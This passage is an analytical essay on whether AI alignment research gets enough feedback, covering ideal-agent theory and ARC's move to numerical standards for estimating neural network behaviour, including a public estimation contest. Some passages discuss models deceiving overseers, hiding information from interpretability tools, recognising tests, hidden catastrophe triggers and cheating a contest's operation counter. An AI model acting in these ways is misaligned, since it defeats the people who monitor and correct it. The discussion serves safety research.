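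Turing is also a less helpful precedent than he seems. Altair wrote that Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers. One commenter doubted this and had the impression that Turing's practical work on computers grew out of his theory. Another recalled that Turing was trying to solve the mathematician David Hilbert's problem of finding a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given mathematical statement is provable. Altair hadn't been confident of the claim and welcomed the correction. Hilbert's question was definite enough for Turing to know when he had answered it, but ideal-agent theorists are still working out what to ask.

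Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, once warned that studying intelligence like physics could lead people to elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. He has since changed his mind and thinks even sociology and ethics should be studied much more like physics. If his earlier warning was right, ideal-agent theorists may be looking for a definition that doesn't exist.

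### Four reasons for doing the work

The evidence that would count against ideal-agent theory depends on why people think it is useful. Issa Rice collected four reasons in 2020, and Rice and Manheim developed them two years later. The last column of this table gives possible evidence against each.

| Reason | Claim | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental utility | The research gives some help with safety, whether or not other research gives more | After many years, nobody who builds or tests AI has found a fault with its help |
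| Deconfusion | People can't align advanced AI while they are this confused about agency, and even a rough theory would help | People who know the theory make as many mistakes about AI as people who don't |
| Precise specification | People need an exact theory so that they can build at least one safe agent from scratch | The properties they want from the agent contradict one another |
| Prediction | People need an exact theory so that they can predict what any agent will do | The theory predicts trained models no better than simple extrapolation from their past behaviour |

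Wei Dai has argued for incidental utility, saying that decision theory can show how an AI might fail by making bad decisions. He also stopped working on decision theory, partly because it might help people build powerful AI sooner. MIRI's staff have mostly argued for deconfusion. Demski expects people will eventually be able to build agents from scratch, as the third reason requires. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for prediction, but Wentworth does.

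Rice and Manheim think Dewey was criticising the hope for an exact theory. If so, the lack of precedents he points to counts less against deconfusion, because a rough theory could improve designers' thinking even if no one applied it to a system. Rohin Shah, however, argues that rough theories are too unreliable to support the long chain of reasoning from agency in general to a safe AI.

Researchers could test the claim about prediction on today's models, but testing the claim about deconfusion would require comparing people who know the theory with similar people who don't. Rice and Manheim also found that supporters have sometimes given more than one of these reasons or left unclear which they meant. Someone who switches between the four reasons can always justify continuing the work, because no single disappointing result counts against all of them.

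### How much slow progress shows

Years of slow progress might also count as evidence against the theory. In a 2021 exchange with Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant divided MIRI's research into three eras, named after Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001–2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014–2016) and himself (from 2017). The people changed almost completely from one era to the next, but Garrabrant thought they had all studied roughly the same thing, agency in general, because people working on the subject naturally end up there. This continuity is weaker evidence than independent rediscovery because, by his own account, he prepared *Embedded Agency* by taking the topics MIRI already worked on and looking for what justified them.

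Wentworth was working on a general theory of agency and gave his plan a better than even chance of succeeding in time. He didn't think MIRI's slow progress should lower that estimate much, because MIRI had mostly been aiming at other things, such as how an agent can reason about itself. Garrabrant replied that MIRI's record should lower the estimate at least as much as if MIRI had shared Wentworth's aim for half as long. But he agreed that it should not lower it by much, since MIRI had averaged only about four publicly visible researchers on the subject over the previous decade.

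Four people working for ten years makes 40 researcher-years, or 20 after Garrabrant's discount. Suppose a general theory is equally likely to take an average of 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, and that success is equally likely in any year. Twenty researcher-years without success would then lower the chance that the average is 100 from 50% to about 46%. Even without the discount, the four researchers would have to fail for 75 years to lower it to 6%.

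Garrabrant was therefore right that MIRI's record was weak evidence against Wentworth's plan. But the same argument supports the complaint about feedback, because when so few people work on a problem, they learn very slowly from their failures that they should try something else.

### Whether today's systems are a fair test

Altair's best reply is that experiments can mislead too. In *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that existing models don't show the phenomenon in question, and that powerful agents would be too dangerous to build just to study them. If future systems differ in kind from today's, a theory that fits today's may fail when people most need it. As a small example, someone who tested one of the DeepMind group's transformers only on sequences of the length it had trained on could have missed how badly it would fail on longer ones.

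The critic replied that people and language models already show some agency, and that language models are cheap to experiment on. If a theory has no implications for either, the critic asked, why trust it about the first powerful AI? Soares himself expects that system to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared ideal-agent theory to string theory, which critics fault for studying energies that no experiment can reach.

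Altair answered that the aim is a theory of agency in general, which should make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work, Altair did not yet have such a theory, so there were no predictions to check. Altair's answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing models don't show the phenomenon, unless the theory would predict how far those models fall short of being agents.

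The worry that future systems will be different is legitimate, but it is a better reason to doubt a theory that succeeds on today's systems than to excuse one that fails on them. A theory of agency is not general if it is wrong about both people and language models. The worry is also weaker than it was in 2014, if Christiano is right that AI now has fewer large changes ahead of it.

### Tests that theorists have set themselves

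Altair does have a quick way to check a definition, which is to test it against examples. *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists some that a theory of optimisation should make sense of, including evolution, a ball rolling downhill and a cap that keeps water in a bottle. If an optimiser is defined as anything that makes a narrow range of outcomes much more likely, the bottle cap is an optimiser, because without it the water could end up almost anywhere. The theorist then has to accept this or change the definition. The check takes minutes, but it depends on the theorist's own sense of the right answer.

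Altair's other check is much slower. In the agenda, Altair hopes to have substantial results, even if they are negative, by the end of the sixth year (the end of 2027). One commenter feared that pressure for faster feedback would drive researchers towards easy questions. Another replied that theorists should at least try to speed up feedback.

A warning sign is useful only if the researcher does something different when it appears. Wentworth named one in advance when he wrote that theory advancing faster than expected while practice advanced more slowly could mean the theory was losing touch with reality. According to the critic, he later tried to develop a practical product quickly and failed, but didn't seem much more worried.

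Cole Wyeth expected that if language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, they should be fairly good at predicting sequences generated by random programs, even with no training on that task. He tested this in a week-long project by giving 10,000 such sequences to several versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They did far better than simple statistical methods and only a little worse than a network he had trained for the task, though he had trained that network for only about a tenth as long as its designers had.

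Wyeth meant this as an attempt to disprove the idea, but the test was easy to pass. A commenter pointed out that even a system that guessed patterns at random until one fitted the data would do fairly well, provided it could express enough patterns. Larger versions of GPT-2 didn't consistently do better, and Wyeth was unsure whether the models were approximating Solomonoff's predictor or doing something else. Still, he found out within a week that his prediction had held.

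The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Applied Agent Foundations*, a training track from 2025, asks participants to find promising theories of agents that nobody has implemented, turn them into working programs and test them. If many people did this, critics would have less reason to say the field lacks feedback loops. So far it is only a plan, and participants could still choose tests that are as easy to pass as Wyeth's.

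### Whether the charge applies to worst-case research

Worst-case researchers also work on paper. In December 2022 Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Christiano that feedback would be hard to get in alignment research generally. He thought people are bad at breaking down abstract ideas like "intelligence" without a lot of numerical feedback, and bad at agreeing about them.

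Alfour also expected AI systems to change in important ways once they left the laboratory. For example, a system might start keeping notes on the internet, and a tool that looked for the system's knowledge only inside its neural network would miss some of it.

Christiano disagreed. He thought researchers could almost certainly reproduce reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure of its success, and find out whether a remedy worked. If deceptive AI became a problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that they could study it the same way.

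Christiano also thought that most plausible approaches to alignment suggest their own tests. If a method requires people to understand a model's internal workings, researchers can try this on a model that isn't yet dangerous. If it requires that a model can't tell a test from real use, they can check whether the model can tell the difference. When Alfour said that systems might learn to hide information from interpretability tools, Christiano asked why researchers couldn't train a harmless system to do so and study it. Alfour expected the important changes to come too late for such experiments.

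Christiano conceded that deceptive AI might never appear in the laboratory and might be impossible to study in real use. That matters more now that some models can recognise a test. But his main answer holds for any method that is precise enough to train a model with, or that has parts researchers can test separately.

The answer doesn't cover the stage at which Builder and Breaker argue on paper. During the ELK contest, no experiment could have shown ARC whether it was rejecting a proposal that would have worked. Worst-case researchers are therefore open to the same charge. It applies less to them than to ideal-agent theorists because they are looking for a training method that people can eventually run. ARC has since made its work easier to check by adopting a goal that it can measure on small networks.

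## Replacing informal judgment with a numerical standard

During the ELK contest, ARC decided by discussion which proposals its counterexamples defeated. It now compares its methods with averaging a network's outputs on random inputs, a test any programmer can run. ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote in November 2025 that the organisation had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

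### Heuristic explanations

After the ELK report, ARC began looking for mathematical explanations of what networks do. For the AI that guards a diamond, it wanted to explain why the camera normally shows the diamond in place. If the camera showed a diamond when that explanation didn't apply, someone might have tampered with it. People couldn't follow such an explanation for a large network, so one program would build it during training and another would use it. ARC called these heuristic explanations, after the informal arguments that mathematicians often trust before they have a proof.

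For example, mathematicians have long believed without proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, about 1 number in 190 would start such a pair. They aren't independent, because when *n* is odd, *n* + 2 is odd too, and divisibility by 3, 5 and other primes has similar effects. Correcting for these effects gives about 1 in 145, which agrees closely with the actual count.

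ARC's work rests on the no-coincidence principle, the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation of this kind that isn't much longer than the fact. What a network does on a precisely defined set of inputs is also a mathematical fact, so it should have an explanation too. Matolcsi recalled from his time at ARC that the team had checked many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a simple argument. One exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believed the conjecture, but the team could find no simple reason for it to be true.

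ARC also had no formal language for heuristic explanations and no agreed way to tell when one was good enough. Matolcsi compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. In this comparison, some colleagues studied tiny networks, which was like laying bricks in Liverpool, while others discussed how to use the finished explanations, which was like building the road in New York.

### The matching sampling principle

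Neyman's benchmark comes from a practical problem. Suppose developers have a detector that flags catastrophic outputs and want to train a model to trigger it less often. They first need to know how often the model triggers it, but running the model on random inputs and counting is impractical if catastrophes are very rare.

In Neyman's example, researchers notice that the detector goes off only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the researchers know from the model's structure that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore 10^-18. Finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs on average, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

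This saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger set off all three on one input in a billion, catastrophes would be a billion times more common than the researchers thought, and 3 million runs would almost certainly miss the trigger. ARC therefore needs a reliable way to find such structure as well as a way to calculate with it.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that for any kind of network, some "mechanistic" estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses about the same amount of computation. The main condition is

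E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where

- M is the design of the network, θ is its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and M_θ(c, x) is its output on an input with two parts, *c* and *x*;
- E_x and E_c are averages over random values of *x* and *c*, and Var_x is the variance of the output as *x* changes;
- π is an explanation of the network's structure, whose length can be at most some fixed multiple of the length of θ;
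- ε is the tolerance, and a smaller ε allows more computation;
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that uses θ, π, *c* and ε to estimate the average output for that *c*.

The estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging that many random runs. For example, if the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25. Setting ε to 0.01 allows time for 10,000 runs, and averaging them gives an expected squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point. The conjecture is that for every M there is a G such that, whatever θ is, some π makes the condition hold for every ε.

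For example, a small circuit might output 1 if A and B are both 1 and B and C are both 1. A naive estimator gives each half a chance of 1/4 and multiplies them to get 1/16. The right answer is 1/8 because both halves use B. A good explanation would include this shared input so that the estimate can be corrected.

Some discrepancies have no deeper reason than chance. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation only has to identify the ten bits, since the estimator can then try every combination. If the estimator has time to try only half of them, it can assume 50% for the rest and still do slightly better than sampling.

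### A loophole and an undefined word

Neyman's first version of the principle didn't include *c*. The estimator had to find only the network's average output, so the explanation could simply state that number. The estimator would then copy it and get a perfect score without any information about how the network works.

The random context *c* closes this loophole by replacing one question with many. If *c* has 40 bits, there are about a trillion possible questions, and an explanation about as long as a thousand parameters can't store an answer to each. It has to contain something that helps with questions nobody chose in advance. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over *c*, because a particular *c* might encode a program too hard for any estimator to analyse without help.

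Random sampling would also meet the repaired condition, since the condition is to match random sampling's accuracy. Only the word "mechanistic" rules it out, and ARC has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator works from the network's structure, without the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a first look at its structure suggests an average output of zero. The estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it updates only on the inputs it has tried and still assumes an average of zero for the rest. That answer is far too low if the network always outputs 1, but ARC would want an explanation of why it does so before the estimator relied on the pattern. This strictness makes more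 sense for a model that might behave well only because it is being tested.

In 2026 ARC tried to find a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attempt failed. ARC considered the sum of an estimator's squared errors over larger and larger computing budgets. For random sampling this sum is infinite, because the squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a series whose sum grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the sum finite, which corresponds to beating sampling by a logarithmic factor. Researchers or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum without judging whether each one was mechanistic.

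ARC found several estimators that achieved this on particular problems. After about six months, just before ARC planned to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. ARC checked it in Lean and concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. The test would also have let in some methods that ARC wanted to exclude. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly instead of choosing them at random, often beat random sampling in the same way but aren't mechanistic.

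The conjecture took about a person-year of work, which Hilton and colleagues now call a strategic mistake, mostly because ARC could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of settling it. But nobody had to argue about whether the counterexample was plausible, the way people had argued about ARC's failure stories. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, so ARC lowered its confidence in the principle only slightly. Nobody can refute the principle as cleanly while one of its conditions is undefined.

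### Random shapes and random networks

The first problem ARC solved under the new standard was to estimate how much of a sphere remains after several random cuts through its centre, each of which removes one side. In a space with many dimensions, ten cuts typically leave about 1/1,024 of the sphere, but the exact share depends on the angles between them. ARC's algorithm takes one cut at a time and approximates what is left with a polynomial whose average it can calculate exactly. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to other problems, such as estimating how many combinations of true and false satisfy a random logical formula. Nothing in these problems is learned, so the estimator needs no explanation, and success on them does not test the hardest part of the principle.

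ARC then moved on to multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and, in ARC's version, replaces any negative totals with zero. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the weights are random, as they are before training. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and uses each layer's statistics to approximate those of the next, without ever running the network on an input.

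ARC proved that, for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers, the method matches the accuracy of sampling in less time, by a factor proportional to the network's width. It then tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The best versions of the method outperformed sampling across amounts of computation that varied by a factor of up to ten million, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. The results for rare events were perhaps more important. *N* random runs give almost no information about an event much rarer than 1 in *N*. With about the same amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated the probability of an event 100 times rarer than 1 in *N* to within 30%.

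The method often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for hardware. It also gets worse as networks get deeper, and it depends on the weights being random. Training can create complicated relationships between units that the method does not account for.

ARC introduced the basic technique in 2022, but says it found the details that made the method accurate only after it refocused its research on outperforming sampling. This is ARC's own account, but it is direct evidence that the standard improved the research as well as how ARC judges it.

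These tests are experiments, even though the networks are small and most need no training, so ARC's current work is no longer theory without experiments. ARC now gets feedback from tests as the bridge engineer does, but unlike her bridge, the networks it tests will not be put to use.

### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

Progress on trained networks has been much slower. *AlgZoo*, published by ARC's vice-president of research, Jacob Hilton (2026), is a collection of tiny models trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. ARC has put substantial effort into one with 432 and still doesn't fully understand it. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than the 432-parameter model.

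ARC has two ways to score an explanation of these models. The simpler one is the comparison with sampling. The stricter one, surprise accounting, adds the surprise that remains after an explanation to any surprise in the explanation itself. For example, a fair coin has a 1 in 2^20 chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, which is 20 bits of surprise. Learning that the coin has two heads removes those 20 bits, but the total still includes any surprise that the coin has two heads. ARC would consider a network fully understood if the total surprise were no greater than the amount of selection that training used to find the network.

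Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough just to match sampling on most of the larger models, including the one with 432 parameters. Hilton's August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still described this target as surprisingly difficult to reach. When a reader asked about it in the comments on *returning to arc*, Christiano replied that ARC couldn't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks".

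Another commenter reported having already computed the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights. The result, 95.3019%, matched a sampling estimate to every digit given. The exact match is a reason to doubt the claim, because a sampling estimate from a million random inputs would typically be off by about 0.02 percentage points, and an independent calculation would be unlikely to reproduce it. The commenter may instead have sorted the errors in a sample into types and added them up again. ARC's standard counts computation as well as error, so other people could settle this by running the method, but the commenter was keeping the code private.

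### A contest with an automatic grader

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC hoped that others would find better methods for deep networks, where its own break down. It also wanted to see how far language models could get when they had a clear number to improve.

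Under the rules published by AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random network with eight hidden layers of 256 units. The program predicts the average output of each unit in the last layer. It can use about 34 billion arithmetic operations, roughly enough to run the network 32,000 times. The grader compares its predictions with averages from a large number of random runs. The score for each network is

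mean squared error × max(0.5, C/B)

where C is the computation the program used and B is its budget. Lower scores are better. A program that uses 60% of its budget has its error multiplied by 0.6, but the multiplier never falls below 0.5, so a very fast and inaccurate program can't win on speed. Someone who relies on plain sampling gains nothing by stopping halfway, because the error doubles when the multiplier halves. If a program exceeds its budget, the grader replaces its predictions with zeros. The final ranking uses new networks, so entrants can't tune their programs to the ones they have seen.

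Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible methods would not use it. The contest therefore also tested this expectation, although a win for sampling after one summer would not show that no better method exists. AIcrowd scheduled the results for 1 October 2026 and a workshop for December.

One first-phase entrant published a record of 69 approaches they had ruled out, with the measurements behind each decision. Entrants in this contest could test and reject ideas themselves, whereas entrants in the ELK contest had to wait for ARC to tell them whether a counterexample covered their proposal.

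The score also created problems. ARC warned that entrants could cheat by changing the program that counts operations, such as by altering the count in memory. AIcrowd promised in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* to re-evaluate earlier entries if feedback led to major changes in how it counted computation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also still relied partly on informal judgment. Of the $100,000 in prizes for the final phase, $80,000 was for the best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC could choose the winners of the prizes for ideas at its own discretion. It was less interested in programs that relied heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. This was sensible, since someone could get an excellent score without learning anything that would help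 with a trained network, but it meant ARC still had to judge informally what it had learned.

### What a good score would leave unsolved

Mean squared error is an odd way to judge estimates of very rare disasters. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion. An estimate of zero is off by one in a billion, so its squared error is 10^-18. Sampling 10,000 inputs will nearly always give an estimate of zero too. But about once in 100,000 attempts, the sample will include a catastrophe and give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, and these overestimates raise the mean squared error to 10^-13. By this measure, always estimating zero is 100,000 times better than sampling, although it gives no warning of a catastrophe.

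Under the matching sampling principle, an estimator can't answer "zero" forever, because it must be accurate at every budget. In this example, "zero" stops being good enough at about a billion runs. But the example also shows that matching sampling alone won't reveal rare catastrophes with a practical amount of compute, so ARC needs to do far better. Neyman expects that an estimator that matched sampling on every network would greatly outperform sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. ARC's results on rare events support this hope for random networks, but it has no comparable result for large trained ones.

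Estimation is also only one part of the plan. As Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes it, ARC would record structure as it formed during a model's training and turn that record into an explanation. The estimator would use the explanation to predict how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and further training would reduce that predicted rate. ARC has to watch the training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that people can learn no more from reading it than from running it. If a finished model's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could explain them.

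Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem about finding and using structure, and writes that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. If its catastrophe detector can be fooled by a false scene on camera, even an excellent estimate of how often the detector goes off will miss the cases that worried ARC in the ELK report. ARC hopes to catch these cases by noticing when a model gets a good result for an unusual reason, but Winer can't begin to say how this would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. An estimator could therefore meet the numerical standard even if ARC had made no progress on this problem.

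### Facts learned from the world

Matolcsi's main technical objection, published in 2025, concerns facts that a network learns from its data. If you type "Barack", a language model may continue with "Obama". The reason lies in American history and can't be deduced from the network, so anyone explaining the model's behavior has to take the pattern as given. But if they can assume learned facts, they might also assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to. Their explanation would then not show whether the model was being honest or only pretending. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could allow the first kind of assumption while ruling out the second.

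He also worried that the search for explanations would waste computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation might use up all its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before it found any sign of deception.

Explanations that refer to goals raise a different difficulty, because the same goal can lead to very different behavior. "A competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that fakes the footage. Yet some explanations of this kind are reasonable, such as saying that a shop has food because its staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Goal-based explanations are often the only short ones available, and Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide when to allow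 them.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. In 2025, ARC might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a given fact about a chess program. Now it expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. An estimator should be able to work out from the rules of chess and the structure of both players how much losing a queen reduces one player's chance of winning. Its answer should be more accurate than an estimate made by playing many games with the same amount of computation.

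The estimator would take facts as given only when they came from outside the computation, such as which questions people ask, and it would prefer simpler ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." Christiano doesn't expect the search to choose "This model always behaves well when asked," because stating it precisely requires describing the model, which makes it about as complicated as the model itself. Winer adds that it is safer to learn about the world from samples than to learn about the model that way, because training has adjusted the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nobody has adjusted the world to do so.

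Christiano wasn't sure that Matolcsi would find these bolder claims more comforting, but they make failure harder to excuse. The AlgZoo models do purely mathematical tasks, so if ARC can't explain them, it can't blame facts about the outside world. This reply is less convincing for language models, which learn nearly everything from such facts. Christiano is fairly confident that ARC can separate learning about the data from the model's own calculations, but he has put off testing this until ARC can explain simpler networks.

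Matolcsi had worried about this order of work because simple mathematical tasks avoid the questions he considered hardest. He said he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method that explained several networks doing different mathematical tasks, and would then have some hope that it could extend to more realistic cases. The AlgZoo models cover four kinds of task, so they would be a natural place to try. When Christiano replied, Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the new answers.

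### Christiano's odds

In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made ARC's researchers obsolete. In *returning to arc*, these goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, applying the same methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't answer. Matolcsi had put the chance of ARC's ambitious plan working at roughly zero, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

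Christiano's estimate combines two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If both bets succeed, he expects a large reduction in the risk of AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce that risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

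He also forecasts a significant chance that ARC will recognise any failure within 6–12 months. This forecast is more useful for judging ARC than the 10% one, because failure on the ambitious goals would be unsurprising at those odds.

But Christiano didn't name a network or a score that would count as failure, so ARC can decide after a bad result how much to give up. In the same essay, he wrote that ARC believed mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. The counterexample found by OpenAI's model is strong evidence against at least one precise version of that claim, and ARC gave up the conjecture but kept the rest of the programme. That was reasonable, because the matching sampling principle requires only that mechanistic estimates do as well as sampling. If ARC still can't match sampling on the 432-parameter model a year after Christiano's forecast,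 it could again say that its main principle hasn't been refuted, unless it decides beforehand that this result would be a reason to stop.
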